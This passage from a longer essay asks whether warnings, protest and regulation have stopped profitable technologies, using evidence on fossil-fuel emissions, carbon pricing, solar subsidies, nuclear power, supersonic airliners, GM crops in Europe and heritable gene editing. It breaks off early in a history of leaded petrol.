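Of the fossil CO2 emitted between 1850 and 2024, 54% came after 1992, the year countries adopted the UN climate convention. Since 1965, emissions have fallen by more than 1% in only four years: 1981, in the slump after an oil shock; 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed; 2009, during the financial crisis; and 2020, during the pandemic.

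Fossil CO2 emissions are probably falling slightly again. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects 38.2 billion tonnes for 2026, down 0.4%. (This total subtracts CO2 that cement reabsorbs, so it isn't comparable with the table.) Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise. It attributes the projected drop mainly to the Iran conflict, which closed the strait of Hormuz and cut emissions from oil by 1.9%, while emissions from coal rose.

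Emissions growth has slowed from about 3% a year in the 2000s to 0.8% a year over the last decade, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Key Targets 2025*. Emissions per person peaked in 2012, and population growth accounts for the whole increase in total emissions since then.

### The Kaya identity

The Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya proposed a simple way to find out what drives emissions:

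emissions = population × (income ÷ population) × (energy ÷ income) × (CO2 ÷ energy)

This equation is true by definition, since everything on the right cancels except emissions. It is useful because each factor can change for different reasons. The calculation below takes population and emissions from the Global Carbon Project, and uses rounded figures for world income from the World Bank and for energy from the International Energy Agency. Income rose from about $36 trillion to $95 trillion a year at 2015 prices, and energy rose from about 367 to 650 exajoules.

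| Factor | Level in 2024 as a multiple of 1990 |
|---|---|
| Population | 1.53 |
| Income per person | 1.72 |
| Energy per unit of income | 0.67 |
| CO2 per unit of energy | 0.96 |
| Emissions | 1.70 |

Emissions reached 38.6 billion tonnes in 2024, but would have reached about 60 billion if only population and income had changed. About nine-tenths of the difference, measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply, came from using less energy per dollar of income. Climate warnings explain little of that reduction. Companies try to save energy anyway because it costs money, and economies use less of it per dollar as they shift from heavy industry to services.

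Switching away from fossil fuels lowers the last factor, CO2 per unit of energy, and in 34 years that factor improved by only 4%. Coal, the dirtiest of the three fuels, actually increased its share of fossil emissions from 38% to 41%, largely because China industrialised with it. (Measuring income by what it buys in each country would make both income growth and energy savings look larger, but would not affect the 4%.)

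Rising income per person did the most to outweigh the improvements. Much of the rise came from people in Asia escaping poverty, so few campaigners would want to reverse it. Any large cut in fossil-fuel use therefore has to come from cleaner energy or less waste.

Cleaner energy now meets a large share of the growth in energy demand. The Global Carbon Project calculates that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles meet two-thirds of that growth, while the Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) estimates that clean electricity met about 40% of it in 2025. The two figures count different things, but both fall short of the 100% that would stop fossil-fuel use from growing. Electricity generation has already passed that threshold. *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that emissions from power stations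 fell by 0.9% in 2025 while the world total rose by 0.7%.

### Why concern was not enough

Public indifference doesn't explain continued fossil-fuel use, at least not now. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries and found that 89% wanted their government to do more about global warming. While 69% said they would give 1% of their income every month to fight it, respondents guessed on average that only 43% of their compatriots would give that much.

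Telling people the true figure might help if they only want to match what others do, but much less if they face a prisoner's dilemma. Agreeing with an interviewer also requires no sacrifice. Voters in Washington State, which usually elects Democrats, rejected a carbon price in 2016 and again in 2018. In France, the Yellow Vests began by protesting against a planned rise in fuel tax and forced the government to cancel it within weeks, in December 2018, which kept fossil fuels cheaper than they would have been.

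People who want to stop using fossil fuels also face lock-in. Unruh (2000) argues in *Understanding carbon lock-in* that technologies and institutions develop together and help keep each other in place. For example, power companies build coal plants, engineers train to run them, and regulators write rules that suit those plants. Once a company has paid for a coal plant, it will keep the plant open as long as the electricity sells for more than the fuel, staff and repairs cost. A new solar farm can force the plant to close only if it sells electricity for less than those running costs and still recovers its own construction costs. Tong and colleagues (2019) calculated that the power plants, factories, vehicles and other equipment that existed in 2018 would emit about 658 billion tonnes of CO2 over their normal lives, which was more than the world could emit and still have an even chance of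 limiting warming to 1.5°C.

Some fossil-fuel companies also encouraged the public to doubt the science. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined forecasts that the company's scientists had made or reported between 1977 and 2003. Between 63% and 83% proved accurate, depending on the test, and on average they were more skilful than those Hansen presented in 1988. Meanwhile, the company ran newspaper advertisements calling the science unsettled. ExxonMobil denies that it misled anyone.

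Doubt about climate science probably delayed American climate laws. It is a weaker explanation for the growth in global emissions, because much of that growth after 2000 came from China, whose government did not dispute the science. Exxon's scientists predicted the warming well, but the company kept drilling because most of the harm would fall on other people. This is evidence against the hope that developers will stop once they understand the danger.

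An oil company that wants to slow down faces the same problem as the one firm that holds back in the ten-firm race. In 2020 BP promised to cut its oil and gas production by 40% by 2030. It reduced the target to 25% in 2023 and abandoned it in 2025, after its shares had underperformed its rivals' and an activist investor had bought a stake. Other producers could have supplied any oil that BP left in the ground.

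In *Three Decades of Climate Mitigation*, Stoddard and colleagues (2021) reviewed nine kinds of explanation for the failure to cut global emissions, including weak international agreements, the fossil-fuel industry's influence, economic models that favour delay, and the lifestyles of the rich. They conclude that power plays a part in all nine, because the people best placed to cut emissions benefit most from the present system. This fits the history of organised campaigns to cast doubt on climate science. But the review doesn't measure how much each explanation contributes, and high fuel taxes are also unpopular with many people who have neither power nor a stake in an oil company, such as the Yellow Vests.

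### Carbon prices and climate laws

A carbon price makes companies pay for each tonne of CO2 they emit, through a tax or permits they must buy. In the ten-firm race, a penalty below 4 changes nothing because all the firms are identical. Real power stations and factories differ, so even a low price will stop those that were barely worth running.

The best evidence on carbon pricing comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch, Khanna and colleagues, 2024), which pooled 483 estimates from 80 studies of 21 pricing schemes. The studies estimate what would have happened without the price, for instance by comparing plants that had to pay with similar plants that did not. At least 17 of the schemes reduced emissions, by between 5% and 21%. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results, narrowed the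 range to between 4% and 15%.

Green's review of 37 studies, *Does Carbon Pricing Reduce Emissions?* (2021), found that carbon pricing generally cut emissions by 0–2% a year. A yearly cut of 2% adds up to almost 10% in five years, so the two reviews are closer than Green's much more sceptical tone suggests. Prices were also low in most of the schemes, and the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research notes in *Carbon pricing works* that the evidence does not yet cover the large recent price increases.

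The bigger limitation is that carbon prices applied to only about a quarter of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2024, by the World Bank's count. Cutting that quarter by 4–15% lowers total emissions by only 1–4%.

Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, used machine learning to search for sudden falls in emissions from one sector of a country's economy, such as transport, that comparable countries did not share. They then checked which policies the government had introduced at about that time. Out of 1,500 policies in 41 countries between 1998 and 2022, they identified 63 successful interventions, which together cut emissions by between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes of CO2. Even the higher figure equals about 17 days of the world's current fossil emissions.

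The method detects only large, abrupt falls, so it misses policies that work gradually, and many of the successes combined several policies. The results therefore don't show that 96% of climate policies fail. Combinations generally did better than single measures. The OECD (2025), which reports the same research, adds that carbon pricing has been less reliable in developing countries, partly because prices there were too low.

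Eskander and Fankhauser (2020), in *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions by national climate legislation*, reach a far larger total. They compared 133 countries from 1999 to 2016 and estimated that each new climate law lowers a country's emissions per unit of income by 0.78% in its first three years and by 1.79% after that. From this they estimated that climate laws cut global emissions by 5.9 billion tonnes in 2016, about 14% of what emissions would otherwise have been, and by 38 billion tonnes over the whole period.

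That is at least twenty times the savings that Stechemesser and colleagues found. Part of the gap comes from gradual effects, which a search for sudden falls will miss. But Eskander and Fankhauser may also credit laws with changes that were already under way, because a country whose heavy industry is shrinking can pass a climate law without giving up much. climatechange.ie's *Guest post* uses the same approach and attributes to climate laws 1.3 billion of the 1.5 billion tonnes by which the G7 countries cut their yearly emissions between 1999 and 2019. That can be right only if everything else that affected those emissions, from economic growth to the cheap shale gas that replaced American coal, nearly cancelled out. The true savings from climate laws probably lie between Stechemesser and colleagues' total and Eskander and Fankhauser's.

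### Britain's exit from coal

Coal supplied about 40% of Britain's electricity in 2012. On September 30, 2024, the country closed its last coal power station.

A carbon tax on power stations caused much of the fall in British coal power. The government introduced it in 2013, on top of the European permit price, and raised it to about £18 a tonne in 2015. A coal plant emits roughly 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour of electricity and a gas plant roughly 0.4, so the tax added about £16 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from coal and £7 to one from gas. The £9 difference was enough to make many coal plants more expensive to run than existing gas plants.

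Leroutier (2022), in *Carbon pricing and power sector decarbonization*, compared emissions from British power stations with those of a weighted combination of other European countries whose power-sector emissions had followed a similar path before the carbon tax. British emissions averaged 26% lower than in that comparison from 2013 to 2017. Leroutier attributes at least 80% of the difference to the tax. European air pollution rules were also pushing old coal plants to close, and wind power subsidies helped to replace them.

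Campaigners contributed to Britain's move away from coal, though it is hard to say how much. Friends of the Earth spent three years pressing for the Climate Change Act, which Parliament passed in 2008 with almost no votes against. In 2007 Greenpeace activists climbed a chimney at Kingsnorth, where the energy company E.ON wanted to build Britain's first new coal plant in decades. E.ON shelved the plan in 2009 and blamed the recession. Britain could also give up coal fairly easily because it had plenty of gas plants and had already closed most of its mines, so few jobs were at risk.

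### How subsidies made solar power cheap

In 2000 Germany began to guarantee anyone who installed solar panels about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, many times the market price. Households and farmers rushed to buy panels. Manufacturers, increasingly in China, built larger factories and learned to make panels with less material and fewer faults. Lower prices brought in more buyers, including people in countries without subsidies. The price of panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of total production, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90%. The reverse may have happened to nuclear power, as Korzekwa argues.

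In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (2018), Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik studied why the price of solar panels fell by about 97% between 1980 and 2012. They broke the cost of a panel into factors, such as the amount of silicon and the size of the factory, and calculated how much changes in each had saved. They attributed about 60% of the fall to policies that helped the market grow. Without those policies, solar power might still have become cheap eventually, but much later.

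Renewable energy overtook coal as the world's biggest source of electricity in 2025, according to figures from the think tank Ember reported in *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’* (Lempriere, 2026). Electric cars' share of car sales rose from under 1% to about a fifth in a decade, according to WRI, an environmental research organisation.

Public pressure contributed indirectly to the spread of solar power. The German law that helped make it cheap came from a coalition that included the Greens, a party that grew out of protests against nuclear weapons and nuclear power, which is also a low-carbon source of energy. China's government had other motives, including exports, cleaner air and less dependence on imported fuel. Fear of climate change was only one of several reasons solar power spread, which may be why it kept spreading when governments lost interest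 in the climate.

### Protest and emissions

Few researchers have tried to link protests directly to emissions. In *Going Green*, Muñoz, Olzak and Soule (2018) compared American states between 1990 and 2007 and found lower CO2 emissions where there had been more environmental protest, after allowing for other differences between them.

The result is encouraging but not strong evidence that protest was the cause. States with many protesters also tend to have voters who want clean air and economies that rely less on heavy industry, and statistical adjustments can't completely remove the effects of these differences. Some of the apparent savings may also have been offset elsewhere, because a state that closes a coal plant can import electricity from its neighbour.

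A successful protest may also do little to reduce global emissions. Harrison's highest estimate was for the effect of protest on British climate policy, but Britain produces less than 1% of the world's fossil CO2. The effect would be larger if other countries copied Britain's laws or bought the cheaper technology those laws encouraged.

### How much warming the response has prevented

The simplest way to guess what would have happened without the climate response is to extend the earlier trend. Fossil emissions grew by 24% between 2004 and 2014. If they had grown by another 24% over the next decade, they would have reached 44 billion tonnes in 2024, 5.4 billion more than the actual total. But growth would have slowed even without the climate response, because China could not have kept building steelworks and power stations at the pace of the 2000s.

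Climate Action Tracker, a research group that assesses government policies, estimated in 2015 that the policies then in force would lead to warming of 3.6°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100. The estimate had fallen to 2.7°C by 2021 and has hardly moved since, according to the tracker's *Historical Progress*. The world had already warmed by 1.3°C by 2024. Measured from that level, the warming still to come fell from 2.3°C to 1.4°C, or by about two-fifths. In the tracker's *little change in warming outlook now for four years* (2025), Niklas Höhne, whose institute helps to run the tracker, credits the Paris Agreement with the fall.

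Policy accounts for only part of the 0.9°C drop. Solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, according to the UN summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), so the 2015 estimate would have come down somewhat without any new laws, although earlier subsidies contributed to that growth. Small changes in the estimate may mean nothing. Climate Action Tracker's estimate recently rose from 2.6°C to 2.7°C, mostly because of revised data, according to its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). Estimates also differ between organisations, and the UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) gives 2.8°C for current policies.

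The newest emissions figures are another reason for caution. *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* (Katz-Rosene, 2026) notes that total emissions are running above all the main scenarios that climate modellers have just adopted, even the "High" one. If governments don't keep the policies behind the lower forecasts, forecast warming will rise again by much of the 0.9°C.

How much appeals contributed to the fall in projected warming depends on which appeals we imagine removing. Without the scientists' warnings, governments would have had no climate policies, though they would still have wanted clean air and secure energy. If new policies produced at least half of the fall, the warnings were necessary for roughly 0.45°C to 0.9°C of it. Protests and petitions added a smaller share. If governments would have adopted between half and nine-tenths of the same policies without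 them, they account for between 0.05°C and 0.45°C. These assumptions are guesses, but even 0.05°C less warming across the whole planet is a larger effect than most campaigns can plausibly claim.

### How the three views fare on fossil fuels

The record on climate warnings strongly supports the view that appeals can't stop a profitable technology. The warnings were correct and nearly every government accepted them, yet the world now burns far more coal, oil and gas than when Hansen testified. The overall effect so far is best described as *slowed*, with electricity partly *redirected*. But solar power shows that governments can deliberately create a substitute and bring it forward by decades. Barnett and colleagues instead treat the availability of a substitute as a feature of the technology, and use it to explain why people could give up nuclear power so easily.

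The closure of Britain's coal plants after a long campaign gives some support to the view that public pressure has stopped profitable technologies. But it took a tax to close them, and gas was ready to replace coal. No protest has ended the use of a fossil fuel while it was still clearly the cheapest option.

The record for binding rules is mixed. Carbon prices worked where governments imposed them, and BP's retreat shows how little one company can do alone. But no treaty makes every country cut its emissions, and Barrett's theory explains why one would be hard to sustain. The Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target and has no penalty for missing it. The biggest improvement so far began when a few countries subsidized solar power without waiting for the others. Germany paid most of the early cost, and its rivals had no reason to undercut it, because cheap solar panels were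 worth buying whatever buyers thought about the climate.

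## Whether public pressure stopped the technologies that stalled

Cars and fossil fuels kept spreading despite decades of warnings. People who think protest works often cite nuclear power, supersonic airliners, genetically modified crops and the editing of human embryos, which all stalled, at least in some countries. Campaigners tend to get the credit when a technology stalls, even if there were other causes.

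### Nuclear power

American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, but only four in 1975 and two in 1978. They later cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. Orders had already collapsed before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, which many people blame for the decline. Mass protest also came too late to have caused it. The anti-nuclear movement's best-known protest, at the Seabrook site in New Hampshire, where police arrested more than 1,400 people, took place in 1977.

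Weaker demand explains much of the fall. Americans' use of electricity had grown by about 7% a year for decades, but after the oil crisis of 1973 it grew by only 2–3%. Demand that grows by 7% a year nearly doubles in ten years, while at 2.5% it rises by only 28%. A reactor took about a decade to build, so utilities now needed less than a third of the expansion they had planned. They cancelled many coal plants too, which fear of radiation can't explain.

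Reactors suffered more than coal plants because construction accounts for most of the cost of nuclear electricity, and interest rates rose sharply in the 1970s. If a company has borrowed $1 billion at 10% to build a reactor, each year of delay adds at least $100 million in interest.

Campaigners caused some of the delay. In 1971 opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland won a court ruling that required the regulator to weigh environmental harm before licensing a reactor, and local groups challenged licences elsewhere. AI Impacts blames safety oversight for a tenfold rise in the cost of building American plants. Regulation alone probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because utilities were also building larger reactors, often with little experience, and paying more to borrow. Protest worked partly by adding to regulation and cost, so nobody can fully separate the effects of the three.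 But demand would have weakened even without the protests.

After the accident, opponents had a clearer success with the Shoreham plant on Long Island. Suffolk County refused to take part in planning an evacuation. In 1989 the owner agreed to close the plant, which had cost about $6 billion and had never sold electricity commercially.

Germany offers stronger evidence that public pressure can work. In 1975 thousands of people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, and the utility never built it. The anti-nuclear movement helped create the Green party, which entered the national government in 1998 and secured a law to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then changed course within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. The last three reactors closed in April 2023.

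Fukushima explains the timing of Germany's phase-out, but Britain, France and the United States kept their reactors after the same accident. Germany had a large movement that had opposed nuclear power for 35 years and a party that could win votes on the issue. Harrison's estimate that protest made the phase-out 10 to 30 percentage points more likely therefore looks low.

The German reactors were also valuable. Their owners had already built them, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion in compensation. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures after Fukushima cost €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution from the coal plants that replaced much of the lost electricity.

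Elsewhere, resistance to nuclear power is weakening as demand for electricity grows again. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island closed in 2019 because it was losing money, but in 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy its output so that its owner could restart it. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025. But new plants are still expensive even where few people protest. The two reactors that Georgia Power finished in 2023 and 2024 cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate.

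### Supersonic airliners

An aircraft that flies faster than sound creates shock waves, which people on the ground hear as a loud bang called a sonic boom. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it flies that fast, along a strip of ground tens of miles wide.

In 1963 President Kennedy committed the American government to building a supersonic airliner. Britain and France were already developing Concorde, and Pan American had taken options on six. *The Supersonic Transport*, by the physicists Primack and von Hippel (1974), compares the decision to an arms race. Officials seemed to realise the technology was premature, but saw no way to stay out while other countries went ahead.

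The financial return looked poor from the start. Kennedy's proposal used market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, which had found "no economic justification" for the programme. Boeing's design then grew from the planned 350,000 pounds to 750,000, which made the sonic boom worse. According to Primack and von Hippel, the aircraft would also have burned about twice as much fuel per seat-mile as a Boeing 747.

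In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested how much noise people would accept. Military jets made 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City in six months, according to CNN's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026). More than 15,000 people complained, and only 73% of residents polled thought they could learn to live with the noise.

Organised opposition began in 1967, when William Shurcliff co-founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. Shurcliff, who had helped to manage a particle accelerator for Harvard and MIT, ran the league in the evenings and at weekends. He addressed newsletters to its 4,000 members with a machine made from scraps of wood, rubber bands and a bicycle handlebar grip. Many newspapers reprinted the league's maps of the "bang zones" under likely flight paths.

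The votes in Congress are unusually good evidence that the campaign mattered, because the programme's economics had been poor throughout. President Nixon commissioned two reviews in 1969, both of which were unfavourable. One recommended ending the programme, but Nixon went ahead. Congress approved the money by a wide margin, although papers from one of the reviews were already public.

In 1970 environmental groups formed the Coalition Against the SST (supersonic transport) and made the aircraft an election issue. The coalition helped persuade fifteen economists, from Milton Friedman to John Kenneth Galbraith, to publish statements against the project. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had led one of Nixon's reviews, testified that the plane would make as much noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. That May the House of Representatives approved funding for the aircraft by only 176 votes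 to 172, and in December the Senate rejected it 52 to 41.

The programme ended in March 1971, when the House voted against it by 215 to 204 and the Senate by 51 to 46 despite pressure from the administration, unions and industry, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST*. In May the Senate voted 58 to 37 against reviving it (The Press, *S.S.T. Vote*, 1971).

*The Great Boomdoggle*, a historian's paper on the campaign, credits the opposition movement with the victory and calls the sonic boom the key to it. Primack and von Hippel admire the campaigners but think Congress turned against the aircraft mainly because it had better uses for the money when the economy was weak and the budget tight. These explanations are compatible, because the boom drew public attention to a programme whose costs were hard to defend.

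Concorde shows roughly what the United States gave up. Airlines once held options on 74 Concordes, but only the state airlines of Britain and France bought any. Pan American and TWA dropped their options in January 1973, before the FAA's ban on civil supersonic flight over land took effect that spring and before the oil crisis. They may have expected the ban, so campaigners could still have influenced their decision. Concorde flew from 1976 to 2003 and had no successor. The United States had dropped out of the race without waiting for its rivals to agree to do the same, and it lost little because the market was small.

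The overland ban has lasted more than half a century but may soon end. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal it. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) proposes to let aircraft exceed the speed of sound if the pressure of any boom at ground level stays below 0.11 pounds per square foot, about a twelfth of the average in Oklahoma City. Aircraft can meet the limit by flying at heights and speeds where the atmosphere bends the shock waves upwards before they reach the ground.

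The FAA says the 1973 rule was meant to protect people from sonic booms, not to ban speed itself. The FAA's proposal would therefore keep most of the protection that Shurcliff's league wanted. The campaign stopped one aircraft, and the rules that followed have led later designers to work on quieter ones.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Genetically modified (GM) crops contain genes that scientists have inserted, often from another species. Most GM crops that farmers grow can survive a weedkiller, produce their own insecticide, or both. Worldwide sales of GM seed rose from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999. American farmers now plant GM varieties on more than 90% of their maize, soybean and cotton land.

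At first Europeans did not seem to mind GM food. From 1996 two British supermarket chains sold clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes, and it sold well because it was cheap. But in March of that year the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. The disease had nothing to do with GM crops, but it made official promises about food much harder to believe. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM food rose from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 46% to 65% in France.

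Campaigners used this distrust well. Their protests were mostly small, but activists who were naked or dressed as superheroes got plenty of press coverage. Others pulled up trial crops or pressed supermarkets to stop selling GM food. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, announced in March 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own products, and within about a year every large British supermarket had done the same.

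The supermarkets had much less to lose by giving up GM ingredients than the seed companies did. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chain with sales of £10 billion a year could save £10 million by using GM ingredients, and that it keeps 25p of every pound customers spend after paying its suppliers. It would lose the whole saving if just one shopper in 250 took their custom elsewhere, so a threat that Monsanto could ignore might frighten a grocer. Once one chain had gone GM-free, worried shoppers had somewhere else to go, so competition made it riskier for the other chains to keep using GM ingredients, whereas in the ten-firm race it penalises firms that hold back.

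Governments acted at about the same time. In 1997 several countries banned GM crops that the European Union had approved. The EU then approved no new ones from late 1998 until May 2004. In June 1999 five governments openly said they would block approvals. Green parties were in office in several countries, and the EU's voting rules made it easy for a determined minority to block the rest.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals and that several national bans lacked a proper risk assessment. It did not decide whether GM food was safe. The ruling had little effect on what European farmers grew. In 2015 the EU allowed member countries to refuse to grow an approved crop without showing that it was dangerous, and 17 of them refused across their whole territory. By 2018 farmers in the EU grew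 GM crops on only about 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

Companies largely gave up on the European market for GM seed. BASF announced in 2012 that it would move its plant biotechnology headquarters from Germany to the United States, and Monsanto said a year later that it would withdraw most of its applications to grow new crops in the EU. The campaign also had effects outside Europe. Monsanto shelved a weedkiller-resistant wheat in 2004, partly because North American farmers feared losing customers in Europe and Japan.

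Campaigners stopped most GM farming in Europe and most sales of food labelled as GM. But Europe still imports large amounts of GM soya to feed its livestock, and shops don't have to label the meat as coming from GM-fed animals.

In June 2026 the EU relaxed its rules for newer methods such as CRISPR, a tool that can alter a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) says the negotiations took more than eight years. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) says plants with a few changes that ordinary breeding could have produced will count as conventional, while more heavily altered ones stay under the GM rules.

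Opponents said that Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders, in a statement carried by EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026). But the easier category excludes plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, and most existing GM crops have those traits. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) points out that gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no comparable route to approval. The law opens Europe to a newer technology but keeps most of the restrictions that campaigners won on older GM crops.

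Harrison put protest's contribution to the original freeze at 30 to 50 percentage points, which seems reasonable. Mad cow disease had already made the public wary, and shoppers saw no benefit in crops designed to help farmers. But the disease gave people no reason to worry about soya, and American shoppers kept buying GM food even though it benefited them no more.

### Heritable human gene editing

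Heritable editing changes the genes of an egg, sperm or embryo, so that the resulting child can pass the changes on to its own children. Histories of scientific self-restraint often begin with the 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California, which was not about heritable editing.

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because an altered microbe might escape and cause disease. Researchers apparently complied. About 140 scientists then met at Asilomar and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the danger. The American government issued detailed guidelines in 1976, the year Genentech, a biotechnology pioneer, was founded.

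The pause was therefore short, and it made a technology safer without stopping it. It was also easy to organise because the researchers knew one another, depended on a few public funders and had no products to sell. The organisers deliberately left the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda.

The restraint on heritable editing developed separately and relies more on law. A 1997 European convention forbids such editing in countries that have ratified it. Since 2015 the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials. A survey published in 2020 found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, though five of the 75 allowed exceptions. It found no country that expressly permitted the practice.

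In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. International scientific bodies had already called such an experiment irresponsible but could not prevent it. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. For years afterwards nobody announced another such birth. The public condemnation and the prison sentence may both have deterred imitators.

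Scientists and companies have had little reason to break the rule so far. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease caused by a single gene can have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. Editing an embryo can also change the wrong part of the genome, or alter some cells and miss others. The rule will be harder to maintain if editing becomes reliable, especially if parents will pay for traits such as height or intelligence.

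Investors are already backing gene editing of embryos. Preventive, a company in San Francisco, announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether the technology can be made safe. Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that Origin Genomics in New York is testing its own method for repairing disease-causing genes, and hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. In 2025, three gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium. The American restriction is part of the annual budget, so it would lapse if Congress failed to renew it.

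### Weak rewards and good substitutes

The usual objection to these cases is that people gave up very little, as Barnett and colleagues argue about nuclear power. The table shows how far this objection applies to each case.

| Case | Reward for developers | What else held it back | Degree of effect | Has it lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear power | Fell sharply after 1973 | Weaker demand, interest rates, building costs | Slowed, mostly for other reasons | Partly; demand is reviving |
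| German nuclear power | Large for existing plants | Fukushima | Halted | Yes, since 2023 |
| American supersonic airliner | Probably negative | Tight budgets, heavy fuel use | Halted; later designs redirected | Yes, but the overland ban may end |
| GM crops in Europe | Large for seed companies, small for supermarkets | Mad cow disease, EU voting rules | Farming almost halted, animal feed unchanged | Mostly, since 1998 |
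| Heritable gene editing | Small so far | Unreliable methods, embryo testing | Slowed | One known breach; companies are now trying |

The supersonic airliner does not show that public pressure can stop a market-driven technology. Campaigners beat a powerful alliance of Boeing, unions and the White House, but they stopped a subsidy for an aircraft that would probably have lost money. American nuclear power is also weak evidence, because utilities would have ordered far fewer reactors even without public opposition. Heritable gene editing is not yet a fair test of whether public pressure works.

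The objection only partly applies to Germany's nuclear phase-out. The reactors were profitable enough for their owners to demand compensation, so the reward was not weak. But Germany could burn coal and import electricity instead, and no rival could use its restraint to take over its economy.

GM crops in Europe are the strongest example of public pressure stopping a market-driven technology. Private companies had developed them for profit, and farmers in other countries bought them in huge quantities. Every new technology has a substitute in whatever people used before, so the availability of conventional seed matters less than how much better GM seed was. American farmers thought it was enough of an improvement to plant it on nearly all their maize and soybean land.

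Even so, there was less to gain from GM crops in Europe than in America, because European farmers grow a great deal of wheat and barley, for which no GM seed was on sale. More importantly, refusing GM crops did not expose Europe to rivals the way dropping out of a technology race exposes a company. Subsidies and tariffs protected its farmers, and American farmers could not sell GM maize to shoppers who refused to eat it. The developers did not have to give up either, because they could sell their seed elsewhere. By 2018 farmers around the world grew GM crops on about 190 million hectares.

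### Pressure before rules

None of these cases refutes a careful version of determinism, because no technology with large, immediate advantages disappeared worldwide. Barnett and colleagues could say that Europe merely declined to use GM crops while others kept improving them. But they would still have to concede that most of a wealthy continent has gone without GM farming for more than 25 years, which is a long time in any industry.

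The GM case is also evidence that public pressure can work without binding rules. Supermarkets dropped GM ingredients while the crops were still legal, and no law required their competitors to follow. They could do this because customers could punish any chain that kept using the ingredients. This pressure depended on labels and on a product people could easily refuse, and it would be much harder to apply to a technology whose users like it and whose dangers fall on others.

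Rules did more to make restraint last. A supermarket can quietly restock a product when the public loses interest, whereas European governments would have had to vote for GM farming in public. Shurcliff's league faded after its victory, but the ban on overland supersonic flight stayed in force. The Asilomar scientists kept their voluntary pause for less than two years, and they had always planned to end it.

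## How leaded petrol, open-air nuclear tests, CFCs and broadcast cigarette advertising were ended

Governments restricted GM crops and supersonic flight. They also used laws to almost completely end leaded petrol, open-air nuclear tests, CFCs and cigarette advertising on American television and radio. All except the nuclear tests had made companies a lot of money.

### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, which let carmakers build more powerful engines. Alcohol also prevented knocking, but lead was cheaper and General Motors could control it through patents. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

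In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey died of lead poisoning after becoming violently insane. Newspapers began asking how the fuel would affect the public. Yandell Henderson, a Yale expert on gas warfare, estimated that 30 tons of lead a year would fall as dust on New York's Fifth Avenue, according to Environmental Health News. Midgley joked about the danger. *Ethyl lead gas history* says industry executives also falsely claimed that there was no alternative.

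The Surgeon General, who headed the US Public Health Service, called a conference in Washington on May 20, 1925. The conference was to determine "whether or not there is a public health question" in making, distributing or using leaded petrol, according to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). Alice Hamilton, a leading American authority on lead, thought the danger to the public was far more important than the danger to workers. She doubted that any measure could protect people once the fuel was in widespread use, according to *Cosmos*.

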